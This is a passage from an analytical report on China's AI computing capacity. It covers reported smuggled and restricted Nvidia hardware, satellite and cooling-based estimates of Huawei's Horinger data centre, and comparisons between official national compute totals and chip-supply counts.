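Nvidia told Bloomberg that a company posting online requests for restricted chips is still far from having a working data centre. It also said that it doesn't support or repair such chips, and that building data centres from smuggled older products makes no business sense. Its first point is right, even though Nvidia has an obvious interest in playing down smuggling. Bloomberg said it had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so.

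### What has appeared in Xinjiang since

Bloomberg's reporters found construction under way outside Yiwu in 2025, near a large solar power tower. This confirms that the project had gone beyond planning documents, but it is weak evidence of which chips the site would use, because a hall built for H100s can hold other hardware.

Later Chinese sources give capacities. They usually write "P" for petaflop/s and, like the official claim of 24,000 petaflop/s, leave out the precision. Even at dense speeds, that makes each figure uncertain by a factor of two:

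| Official or company figure | Capacity (P) | H100s needed if 16-bit | H100s needed if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang data centre serving other cities, reported July 2025 | 24,000 | 24,300 | 12,100 |
| Second phase of the Yiwu cluster, July 2025 | 7,000 | 7,100 | 3,500 |
| Scheme supplying Chongqing from Xinjiang, December 2025 | just over 10,000 | 10,100 | 5,100 |
| All of Xinjiang, target for the end of 2026 | 60,000 | 60,600 | 30,300 |

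The Yiwu figure comes from Envicool (2025), which supplied the site's cooling equipment and said that the second phase was in operation, with 250 racks. The number of racks gives a rough check on whether the 7,000 P were measured at 16-bit or 8-bit precision. If the chips were H100s, a 16-bit figure would mean about 28 chips and some 40 kilowatts per rack, while an 8-bit figure would mean 14 chips and 20 kilowatts. Envicool's equipment cools the racks with air, which is much easier at 20 kilowatts, so the 8-bit reading seems a little more likely. This evidence is weak, however, because the racks may hold some other chip.

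The December figure is harder to reconcile with the first one. Zhao and Zhu (2026) reported in the Chongqing Daily that the scheme had passed 10,000 petaflop/s that month and had over a hundred customers, including the carmakers Changan and Seres. But officials had claimed 24,000 petaflop/s at least five months earlier. Perhaps the first figure described a plan, or Chongqing was using only part of the site. A change of precision would also explain the gap, because hardware rated at 24,000 petaflop/s at 8-bit would be rated at 12,000 at 16-bit.

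The regional target is the best evidence that the plans of 2024 have not come true. Shi (2026) reported in the Xinjiang Daily in June that the whole region hoped to reach 60,000 P by the end of the year. The chips planned for Yiwu alone would supply about 80,000 P at 16-bit and 160,000 P at 8-bit. So at the usual AI precisions, either most of them never arrived or officials are leaving them out of the total. Officials may be leaving them out because of the sanctions risk, but they routinely advertise their computing capacity.

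The Chongqing government's plan for a computing hub (2026) also suggests that Yiwu had no working cluster of 80,000 chips. In June 2026, the plan still listed clusters of 10,000 chips at the city's Xinjiang base among the things to build, which would have been an odd goal if the much larger cluster was already running.

Construction continues in the area. In May 2026, Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* described a room with hundreds of servers at a cluster in Hami, the city that administers Yiwu County. The Yiwu plans required about 10,000 servers. If each server in the Hami room held eight AI chips, the room would contain a few thousand chips. In September, the state-owned China Mobile and the private firm Alibaba Cloud started work on a new computing centre in Yiwu. Without knowing which chips it will use, outsiders cannot assume that this centre fulfils the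 earlier filings.

### Why announcements run ahead of the hardware

Local governments in China use financial incentives to attract data centres. Xinjiang has offered a 20% discount on electricity, and The Decoder also lists free electricity quotas and operating subsidies. Developers who hope for these benefits have a reason to describe their projects as large. If they later install fewer chips than they described, they can say the remaining phases are delayed.

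Many of the buyers knew little about AI. Companies and local governments had rushed to buy chips because they believed owning them would guarantee a profit, according to two November 2024 articles in the Chinese outlets Caijing and TMTPost, summarised by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. A technical expert told TMTPost that speculators had "stuffed them into a random data center" without solving problems such as instability. Caijing counted at least 30 tenders for AI computing centres by mid-October 2024, worth at least 27.5 billion yuan.

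An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, sorts China's "10,000-GPU clusters" into three groups. In a "fake" one, the owner's 10,000 chips are spread across several sites, with perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand at each. In a "pseudo" one, all the chips are in one data centre but work on separate models. In a "true" one, all 10,000 can train a single model together. The distinction is sound, though An has some interest in disparaging small private clusters because Alibaba Cloud competes with their owners.

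The difference between fake and pseudo clusters affects what an outsider can conclude from an announcement. A fake cluster adds to the national total but can't be used for a large training run. The owner of a pseudo cluster, however, might turn it into a true one by improving the network and the software that assigns work to the chips. An agreement that limited only single clusters could therefore ignore fake clusters but would have to monitor pseudo ones.

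Idle chips widen the gap between the computing capacity that owners announce and the amount in use. TMTPost estimated that in the first half of 2024, Chinese AI computing centres had 1.7 billion chip-hours available and customers used 560 million of them, or about a third. Demand has changed a lot since then. Shi quotes the head of one Urumqi operator saying that over 90% of its capacity is in use.

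A capacity figure can also grow without anyone buying chips. That operator has 1,021 P installed at its industrial park in Urumqi, but advertises more than 5,000 P by including outside computing it can reach through its platform. Chongqing has a similar but larger figure, a target of 100,000 P by 2027 (down from 110,000 P in an earlier draft of the plan). The draft defines the figure as all the AI computing that the hub can direct, some of which is in Xinjiang. Xinjiang presumably counts that computing too, so adding these figures together would count the same chips twice, even if each is accurate.

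Beijing has tried to stop the waste. According to TMTPost, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, stopped approving energy quotas for new data centres, with possible exceptions for projects that used Huawei chips in one of eight national hubs. Some local governments also began to set stricter terms for contractors. The city of Dezhou wanted one firm to build its centre and run it for at least five years, with a minimum income from computing each year. Such a contract is better evidence of a working cluster than an ordinary construction permit, because the contractor is responsible if nobody uses the chips.

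### Blackwell servers in Shanghai loan documents

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia Blackwell hardware was listed as collateral for loans to two companies active at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The Straits Times carried the report as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100 and H200, and shipping it to China has always legally required an American licence.

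The first company, Shanghai Shuoyao, borrowed 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The collateral included a GB300 NVL72, a rack about two metres tall that holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive had claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. The bank's filings gave the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database. The database listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese firm that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and gave a model name that matched Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72.

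The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. The state link is the lender, a finance-leasing firm wholly owned by a local government agency in Shanghai. Kezhan's majority owner is a parent company in Tokyo. The loan shows that a state-owned firm was willing to lend against restricted hardware, but not that the government owned the hardware or directed its use.

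Kezhan also disclosed 32 H200 servers at the site but gave no serial numbers. Customs data show that in May 2025 the company received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia, priced at $264,108 per unit, or about 42 units. The paperwork described them as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers, and the price was consistent with servers containing H100s or H200s. The records don't link this shipment to the 32 servers, but they do suggest that Kezhan was importing machines of that kind.

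The rack in Shanghai is far better documented than the chips in the western deserts, but there is far less of it:

| | Xinjiang and Qinghai plans | GB300 rack in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted chips | More than 115,000 | 72 |
| Stage | Before purchase | Pledged to a bank |
| Cost of a false entry | Probably small | The bank could lose its money |
| Outside check on the hardware | None | Serial number matched a real product |
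| Evidence that the chips are in use | None | None |

The rack is very likely where the borrower said it was, because a lender has good reason to check that its collateral exists. This isn't proof, since a dishonest borrower who knew the serial number of a genuine GB300 rack elsewhere could have copied it if the bank didn't check, and Bloomberg does not report seeing the machine.

How it got there is unknown. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought it. Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Huang founded and that American officials are investigating over possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg has no evidence that it sent hardware to the site. If American officials obtained Gigabyte's sales records, they could use the serial number to find the first buyer and trace the rack from there. They could not do this with an investment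 plan that lists only an "H100 server".

The loan documents cover only the equipment that the companies pledged, so outsiders have to estimate the size of the whole site from plans. Local media described a facility for as many as 800,000 servers. If these were all eight-chip H100 servers, they would draw about 9,100 megawatts, nearly nine times as much as Amazon's site at New Carlisle, so either most of them would have to be ordinary servers or the figure is exaggerated. The construction plans that Bloomberg examined were more useful because they state both total processing power and energy input. That ratio of processing power to energy would be extremely difficult to achieve with Chinese chips, so the developers probably planned to use foreign ones from the start.

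### Whether outsiders will keep seeing such records

All of this depends on documents that Chinese officials could withdraw. They had redacted documents after earlier foreign reports, and Bloomberg's report on Xinjiang gave them an obvious reason to redact more. Yet the bank filings on the GB300 date from November 2026, sixteen months after that report. Bloomberg could also still look up the companies' shareholders and business activities through Qizhidao, a Chinese information service.

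Government contracts have remained useful too. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, based a study of data centres in Xinjiang on regional government documents from 2024 and 2025, and found American and Taiwanese technology in projects across the region. The study is only weak evidence that such documents would also reveal AI clusters. In one of its two main cases, a school's surveillance system, the chips were not powerful enough for the export controls to cover, and officials have less reason to hide such purchases.

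Withdrawing the records completely would harm Chinese businesses, because suppliers need tenders in order to bid and lenders need filings to defend their claims on borrowers' equipment. Officials could instead limit access to domestic users, which would hurt foreign researchers more than Chinese businesses. Companies can also include less detail in the records. Kezhan's lender accepted a description of the H200 servers without serial numbers, so Bloomberg could not look them up in the warranty database.

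## Huawei's Horinger campus measured from satellite images

Satellite images can reveal a data center even if officials take its filings offline, because a row of buildings with rooftop cooling towers is hard to hide. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has such a site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, a northern region with cheap electricity and a cold climate. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated, mainly from satellite images, that the buildings already running held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, with combined computing power equal to 81,000 H100s.

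Huawei, a private company, owns the chips, and the state's role is planning. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the campus is part of "East Data, West Computing", a national programme that moves data processing from the crowded east to regions with spare land and energy.

### Finding the buildings and measuring their cooling

Land clearing began in October 2023 in three zones, called West, South and North. All three now contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, so their shape is of little use in determining what is inside. Epoch AI instead looks for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and a substation. In China, a substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, but analysts can recognise it by the cables coming out.

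In the North zone, Cottier and Bye saw far fewer cooling towers, and one roof had no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, and almost all of that power turns into heat, so the North buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Their equipment had not changed for at least six months, so they probably weren't waiting for more. Excluding this zone left four finished buildings with dense cooling, two in the West and two in the South.

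The next step was to work out how much heat the cooling units on those four buildings could remove. Epoch AI has a model that predicts this from the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The model draws on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The result then gives the IT power, which is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, without cooling and other overheads:

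IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because power supplies and lighting also give off heat.

For a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate was within 1% of the cooling capacity implied by a permit. The site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these the model predicted that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The permit lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the permit implies 211.7 megawatts.

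For the four buildings at Horinger, the method gives an estimate of 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI expects estimates like this to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which would put the real capacity between about 200 and 400 megawatts. Based on product specifications, the error could be as large as a factor of two, because the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But its early predictions had larger errors, and it used these same comparisons to adjust the model, so the model may be less accurate at a new site.

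Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author contributed to Epoch AI's project, treats satellite images as one of several ways to check a future agreement on AI.

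### Judging whether a building is running

A finished building may be empty, so Cottier and Bye also looked for signs of activity. The most useful sign is coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear because a satellite camera can record each colour at a slightly different moment, while the blades are turning. Another sign is water vapour above a cooling tower. They also checked that cranes and other construction equipment had gone, and at one building they noticed parked cars.

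The signs don't always appear together. In an image from 5 March 2026, there was vapour above some of Building 1's towers but none above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. By 12 May the crane was no longer a concern, Building 4's fans were moving and cars were parked in front. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each building's start to the image that first showed it running:

| Building | Zone | First seen running, or expected | IT power added (MW) | H100e added |
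|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (expected) | 46 | 23,000 |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (expected) | 135 | 37,000 |

These are the latest possible start dates. Building 4 could have started at any time in the nine or ten weeks between the March and May images. Moving fans show only that something inside is giving off heat, so the building could be half full or the equipment could be undergoing a test.

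The most recent high-resolution image dates from 20 August, so the expected date for Building 2 is based on a local government announcement instead. According to the announcement, the building passed its completion filing around 23 September, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers.

The first three buildings add up to 170 megawatts, well below the 286 megawatts that the cooling could support, partly because Building 2 isn't running yet. The rest of the gap comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about 76% of Huawei's racks are in use, which is the share reported for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. Multiplying 286 by 0.76 gives 217 megawatts, almost exactly the 216 that Epoch AI expects once Building 2 opens.

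This is a fairly bold assumption, because the New Area has 62 data-centre projects at various stages, including ones for banks and for the state-owned China Mobile, and a chip company's own AI buildings could easily be fuller than average. The three running buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if full and about 53,000 if half full, compared with the estimate of 81,000. Outsiders can't tell from satellite images how full the buildings are, though a thermal image might help. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones at other sites.

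### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power needed per chip. It calculates the power per chip by multiplying the chip's own power by an allowance for the processors, memory and network around it. The standard allowance for chips not made by Nvidia is 1.74. The published totals for Horinger come to about 1,500 watts per chip, so with that allowance the chip itself would use roughly 860 watts.

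That calculation depends on the chip type, which the images don't show. Cottier and Bye inferred it from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. They inferred that Building 1, which was running by June 2025, has mostly 910Cs and some 910Bs, and that the later buildings have only 910Cs. The exact lag probably matters most for Building 1, because it opened while Huawei was switching from the 910B to the 910C.

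Some direct evidence suggests that the campus uses the 910C. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed for training and running large models. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a system of this kind that links 384 of the 910C chips. But the documents don't give the number of these systems in each building. Huawei's overall sales are only a rough guide to what it installs in its own halls, because it might send its best chips to customers or keep them.

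The conversion to H100-equivalents is simple by comparison. Cottier and Bye count one 910C as 0.76 of an H100:

105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800 H100e

The 8,000 910Bs add the equivalent of 1,500 to 3,000 H100s, depending on whether they run faster at 8-bit precision than at 16-bit. The total is therefore 81,300 to 82,800, which agrees with the published 81,000, allowing for rounding. The factor of 0.76 comes from Huawei's specifications. DeepSeek measured the 910C at 60% of an H100 in its tests, which would make the 910Cs equivalent to only 63,000 H100s.

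The projection for early 2028 adds Building 6, which can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that these will be Ascend 950DTs, a newer Huawei model, and again applies the 76% occupancy rate. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100:

100,000 × 0.76 × 0.5 = 38,000 H100e

Adding this to the 104,000 expected after Building 2 opens gives 142,000, compared with a published figure of 141,000. The opening date is based on the average of two construction times. Earlier buildings took about two years from the start of the shell, and Epoch AI estimates 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu.

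Building 6 also shows why power alone can mislead. It would raise the site's IT power by 63% but its computing power by only 36%. If Huawei filled it with 910Cs at the present ratio of chips to power, its 135 megawatts would add about 64,000 H100e, not 37,000. The difference would be larger still with foreign chips. Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell system does 2.6 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's competing 910C system, so 170 megawatts of Blackwell hardware would be worth about 210,000 H100e. Huawei is unlikely to fill its flagship campus with a rival's chips, but outsiders can't be as confident about other Chinese owners.

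Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's total sales, which Epoch AI puts at 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used about 11% of those chips, which is believable for one of the company's main sites. The comparison shows that the result is possible, but it is weak evidence that the result is right, because 5% or 20% would also have been believable and because the chip type came from the same sales estimates.

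### Substations, generators and the official total

Epoch AI compared its cooling estimate with two other measures of power, which Xataka reports. The four figures now in circulation describe different things:

| Figure | Megawatts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling on four buildings | 286 | The IT power that the cooling equipment could support |
| Three running buildings | 170 | The estimated IT power at 76% occupancy |
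| Substation | 304 | The most electricity that the equipment can pass on from the grid |
| Backup generators | 230 | The load that the operator could keep going in a power cut |

The substation figure of 304 megawatts is only 6% above the cooling estimate of 286, but the two agree closely only if Epoch AI had already converted the 304 to IT power. A substation normally has to supply the cooling and lighting as well as the computers. Epoch AI usually assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power, so a site with 286 megawatts of computers would need 343 to 400 megawatts. If 304 megawatts is the substation's full capacity, it could support only about 217 to 253 megawatts of IT power. In that case, Huawei may have installed extra cooling as a reserve, or the cooling estimate may be a little high.

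Generator capacity is a weaker guide because, although many operators buy enough to cover their peak demand, some buy much less, and Epoch AI finds that this is increasingly common at the largest AI sites. The 230 megawatts of generator capacity at Horinger is therefore best read as a rough minimum for the power Huawei planned to use. Still, these figures give no reason to think the cooling estimate is wrong by a factor of two. Some disagreement is normal, since six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which is far better documented.

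Epoch AI calculates Horinger's capital cost of $6.4 billion by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, the rate it uses at every site. The cost is therefore not a separate check on the power figure.

The local authorities provide a more independent comparison. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports that, according to official documents, the Horinger New Area already has 146,000 petaflop/s of AI computing installed. The documents don't give the numerical precision, so, as with the figures for Xinjiang, one H100 may count as either 0.99 petaflop/s (16-bit) or 1.98 (8-bit). For Huawei's campus, the 8-bit total comes from Epoch AI. The 16-bit total uses Patel and colleagues' speed for the 910C system, 300 petaflop/s for 384 chips, and adds 3,000 petaflop/s for the 910Bs.

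| If the 146,000 petaflop/s are | Whole New Area (H100e) | Huawei's campus (petaflop/s) | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 147,600 | 85,000 | 58% |
| 8-bit | 73,800 | 160,000 | 110% |

If the officials used 8-bit figures, Epoch AI's estimate would give Huawei alone more computing power than the entire zone. So either the officials used 16-bit figures or Epoch AI's estimate is too high. The second explanation is possible, because at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 36,000 H100e, Huawei would account for about half of the 8-bit total.

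Figures for the whole of Inner Mongolia make the 16-bit reading more likely. Officials put the region's computing power at 363,000 petaflop/s in August 2026. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates another campus in the region, belonging to the data-centre company VNET, at 123,000 H100e. Together, the two campuses would have about 400,000 petaflop/s at 8-bit precision, again more than the official total, but only about 200,000 at 16-bit. For the 8-bit reading to be correct, Epoch AI would have to have overestimated both sites, which is possible because it used the same method for both.

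Epoch AI assumes that the VNET site uses only 910Cs, yet estimates that it has about 15% more computing power per megawatt than Building 5 at Horinger, which supposedly also uses only 910Cs. Some other factor in the two calculations must differ.

### How much of the uncertainty is about chips

Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for the three buildings running now. The upper end matches the 2028 projection only by coincidence. If an agreement limited each site to 100,000 H100e, outsiders using this estimate could not be sure whether Horinger complied.

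Most of that uncertainty seems to come after the cooling step. If a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, it should be within a factor of about 1.5 90% of the time, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale. The H100e range extends by a factor of almost 2 on either side of its middle, so the remaining steps would have to contribute an error of about a factor of 1.7 together. This split is approximate because Epoch AI may not have built its range this way, but it fits the evidence, since cooling equipment is visible and obeys physical limits, while occupancy is guessed from an average for a whole development zone and chip type from an average for a whole company.

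Chip type is the weakest of these steps. Occupancy can't exceed 100%, so an error in that figure could raise the estimate by a third at most, while a different chip could more than double it. The image-based method works best at Horinger because Huawei makes its own chips and has an obvious reason to use them. A hall with the same roof but an unknown tenant would be much harder to assess.

The images don't show who uses the campus or what they run on it. The fans would look the same from above whether the chips were training one large model, answering millions of chatbot queries or running simulations for the army. Local officials say that more than 80% of the New Area's computing power serves Beijing, about 400 kilometres away, and Cottier and Bye expect Huawei's campus to have a wide range of customers. Epoch AI points out that one data centre can run many jobs at once or divide its chips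 among several companies.

### The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab

Outsiders have visited another campus in Inner Mongolia but still don't know who uses its chips. Envision, a private Chinese energy company that makes wind turbines, is building the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, one of the eight hubs in the "East Data, West Computing" programme. The research firm SemiAnalysis visited in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes what the firm found, including a 5-megawatt hall with an unusual power supply, but identifies the customers only as two internet companies.

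CNN has also reported from Ulanqab. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* relays CNN's account of the city's Bayin industrial park, where the names of Huawei, VNET and the video company Kuaishou appear on the buildings and guards scan construction workers' faces. A reporter at the gate can learn who owns a building, which may be unclear from satellite images, but the company named on the building may not be the one using the chips.

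Published figures for Galaxy's size differ by more than a factor of ten. Envision told the state-run Global Times that it plans 2 gigawatts in total (*Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan*, 2026). Al Jazeera studied satellite images of the site and put the first phase at nearly 200 megawatts, according to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*.

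| Published size (MW) | Reported by | What it may count |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Tom's Hardware | IT power of the first phase |
| Nearly 200 | Lebanon24 | First phase, perhaps including cooling and spare capacity |
| 240 | Tom's Hardware | Expected load of the first two phases |
| 800 | Tom's Hardware | IT power of all four phases, planned for the end of 2027 |
| 2,000 or more | Global Times, Lebanon24 | Envision's long-term plan for the site |

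The 240-megawatt figure is consistent with Envision's stated goal of meeting over 60% of the first two phases' electricity needs from wind farms with a capacity of 420 megawatts. Wind farms there produce 35–40% of their capacity on average, so these would supply about 147 to 168 megawatts, or 61–70% of 240.

Cooling can't explain the gap between 800 megawatts and 2 gigawatts. Even if the site used 1.4 times its IT power, the four phases would need only 1,120 megawatts. Edison suggests in *China Is Building a Massive AI Data Center to Rival America's Stargate* that the larger figures may include later stages or use a different project boundary, which seems likely. Envision also says that the campus will have room for a million AI chips. At Horinger's 1,500 watts per chip, a million would need 1.5 gigawatts of IT power, or about 2 gigawatts with cooling, so that claim refers to the long-term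 plan rather than the 800 megawatts under construction.

Even the opening date depends on what counts as opening. Envision announced that the campus had gone into operation on 6 August 2026, but Al Jazeera reported that the customers received the first phase in late October. The satellite images show that the site was farmland and a small village in July 2025, so the company can't have exaggerated the speed of construction by much.

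Galaxy's design could make it harder to measure from above. Its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, and it has no conventional central chillers, so an analyst using a model made for chillers might repeat Epoch AI's mistake in Wisconsin. Galaxy's low cost also gives reason to doubt Epoch AI's price for Horinger. SemiAnalysis estimates that Envision's construction cost less than $3 million per megawatt, while Epoch AI's standard rate includes $12 million for construction. At Envision's price, Horinger would have cost at least $1.5 billion less than Epoch AI calculated.

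The identity of Galaxy's customers matters more for computing power than any of this, because they may decide which chips go in. If the racks are full, the first 120 megawatts would supply about 57,000 H100e with the mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes at Horinger, or roughly 150,000 with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

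## How much AI compute China has in total

Outsiders have studied only a handful of Chinese campuses as closely as Horinger, so they can't find the national total by adding up sites. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger holds about 3% of the AI computing power that the Chinese government says the country has. Researchers have tried to check the government's figure by counting the chips China has obtained and working out how many its AI services must need.

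### The official totals

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regularly announces the country's "intelligent computing power", its name for computing capacity suited to AI. A vice-minister put it at 788 EFLOPS (exaflop/s) at the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). China Daily (2026) reported 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, and Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026) reported 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September 2026.

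Unlike many local announcements, these national figures come with a precision. The ministry's report for the first quarter of 2026, which China News Service's *工信部:一季度我国数字产业收入9.5万亿元 同比增长12.9%* (2026) reproduces, gives 1,882 EFLOPS and labels it FP16, meaning 16-bit numbers. The National Data Administration, another government agency, uses the same label for the 1,590 in its annual report, according to Xinhua. (This also makes it a little more likely that officials in Inner Mongolia were using 16-bit figures.) An H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so the March total converts as follows:

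1,882 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) = 1.9 million H100s

| End of | Official AI compute (EFLOPS, 16-bit) | Same speed in H100s | Increase in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 | |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 1,070,000 | 270,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1,610,000 | 540,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1,900,000 | 300,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2,210,000 | 310,000 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2,620,000 | 410,000 |

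The June 2026 figure comes from the National Bureau of Statistics (2026). The September 2025 figure is calculated from Zhou and Zhao's report that the total grew 146% in the following year.

The FP16 label doesn't show whether operators reported Nvidia's advertised speeds, which assume sparsity. In the extreme case where every operator did, 1,882 EFLOPS would take only 0.95 million H100s. The answer would be the same if the label were wrong and the figures were 8-bit.

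The ministry's AI computing figures for 2024 can't be compared directly with later ones. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites ministry figures of 280 EFLOPS for all computing power at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS for AI. Three months later, AI computing power alone was 748 EFLOPS, according to Digital China Summit (2025). China can't have multiplied its AI capacity by eight in one quarter, so the ministry must have changed how it counts, perhaps by measuring speed at 16-bit rather than 32-bit precision.

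Some reports mix the two series. Digital China Summit also puts the 748 EFLOPS at 35% of the national total, which would make that total about 2,100 EFLOPS. The 35% almost certainly belongs to the older series, because a government plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set the same share as a target for 2025, with a total of 300 EFLOPS. In November 2026, Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* gave a national total of more than 3,100 EFLOPS, so AI accounts for over 80% on the new measure.

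Government bodies don't fully agree on the total. The head of the National Institute of Data Development put it at 2,400 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). That is about 10% more than the 2,185 EFLOPS announced at a government press conference.

It is also unclear how officials arrive at the total. The ministry's first-quarter report counts 14.45 million equipment racks in use, for computing of every kind, but doesn't list facilities or chips. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), published by the state trade-promotion body CCPIT, says that a national platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can assign work to 110 EFLOPS of computing. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports that a second platform had pooled 362 EFLOPS by September 2026. That is 14% of the official AI total. The rest of the total presumably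 relies on reports from operators and local governments, which both have reasons to exaggerate.

### The "6,000 times" headline

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post compared the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS with China's computing power on the TOP500 list. Its article, which The Star ran as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, describes a possible "dark pool" of compute. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that the Chinese machines on the list total about 0.3 EFLOPS.

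The two figures are not directly comparable, as the article itself acknowledges. The ministry adds up the 16-bit speeds of AI hardware across the whole country, apparently from chip specifications, while the TOP500 figure covers only submitted machines, tested at 64-bit precision. According to the article, the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS would fall to roughly 120–230 EFLOPS at 64-bit precision.

Even that conversion probably overstates China's 64-bit capacity. An H100 is about 15 times slower at 64-bit than at 16-bit, and applying that ratio gives 127 EFLOPS, near the bottom of the article's range. The real figure is likely to be lower still, because many AI chips have very little circuitry for 64-bit work.

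After the adjustment, the ministry's figure is still 400 to 750 times the total on the list, mostly because operators don't submit systems to it. If the comparison had been made two months later, LineShine's entry alone would have cut the headline ratio from 6,000 to about 750, without any change in China's total AI compute.

### Did the total double in six months?

Between June and December 2025, the official total grew by 802 EFLOPS, equal to 811,000 H100s. It is hard to find that many chips.

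By ChinaTalk's count, described below, Chinese chip companies have produced 904,000 H100e in total, most of it since early 2024. If half of this went into service in those six months, it would have added 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100e during 2025, which would add another 240,000 over six months. Legal imports had mostly stopped, because Washington restricted the H20 in April and Beijing discouraged purchases after Washington relented in July. These generous assumptions give 692,000 H100e, still about 120,000 short.

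H20s that companies had bought before April and installed late could fill the gap. But two-thirds of the growth came in the last three months of the year, when the total rose by the equivalent of 540,000 H100s. That increase equals 60% of everything that Chinese chip companies had supplied, by ChinaTalk's count.

The official rack count suggests another explanation. It grew by 27% in those six months, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million, but by only 5% in the next quarter. Officials probably added facilities to the year-end count that had already been running for some time, though construction may instead have slowed sharply.

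IDC, the market research firm whose Chinese totals Pilz and colleagues used, reports slower growth. With Inspur, a Chinese AI server maker, it reported 725 EFLOPS for 2024 and forecast 1,037 for 2025, according to the journalist Gu Yekai. The latest edition forecasts 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. An 87.9% rise implies 1,371 for 2025, well above the earlier forecast but 14% below the ministry's figure. IDC isn't a fully independent check, since Inspur benefits from talk of rapid growth. But both sources indicate that China added a great deal of compute in 2025, and the ministry may have recorded some of it late.

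The figures for 2026 raise the same problem. The official total rose by the equivalent of about a million H100s in nine months. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* forecasts that Huawei will make 300,000–600,000 of its 910C chips in the whole year, equivalent to 230,000–460,000 H100s. Even at the top of that range, nine months of 910C production would explain only about a third of the growth. The rest would have to be other Chinese chips, foreign chips or older hardware that officials had not counted before.

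### ChinaTalk's count of the supply

In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria published a supply-side count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. He added up the chips that China had bought, made, smuggled or rented:

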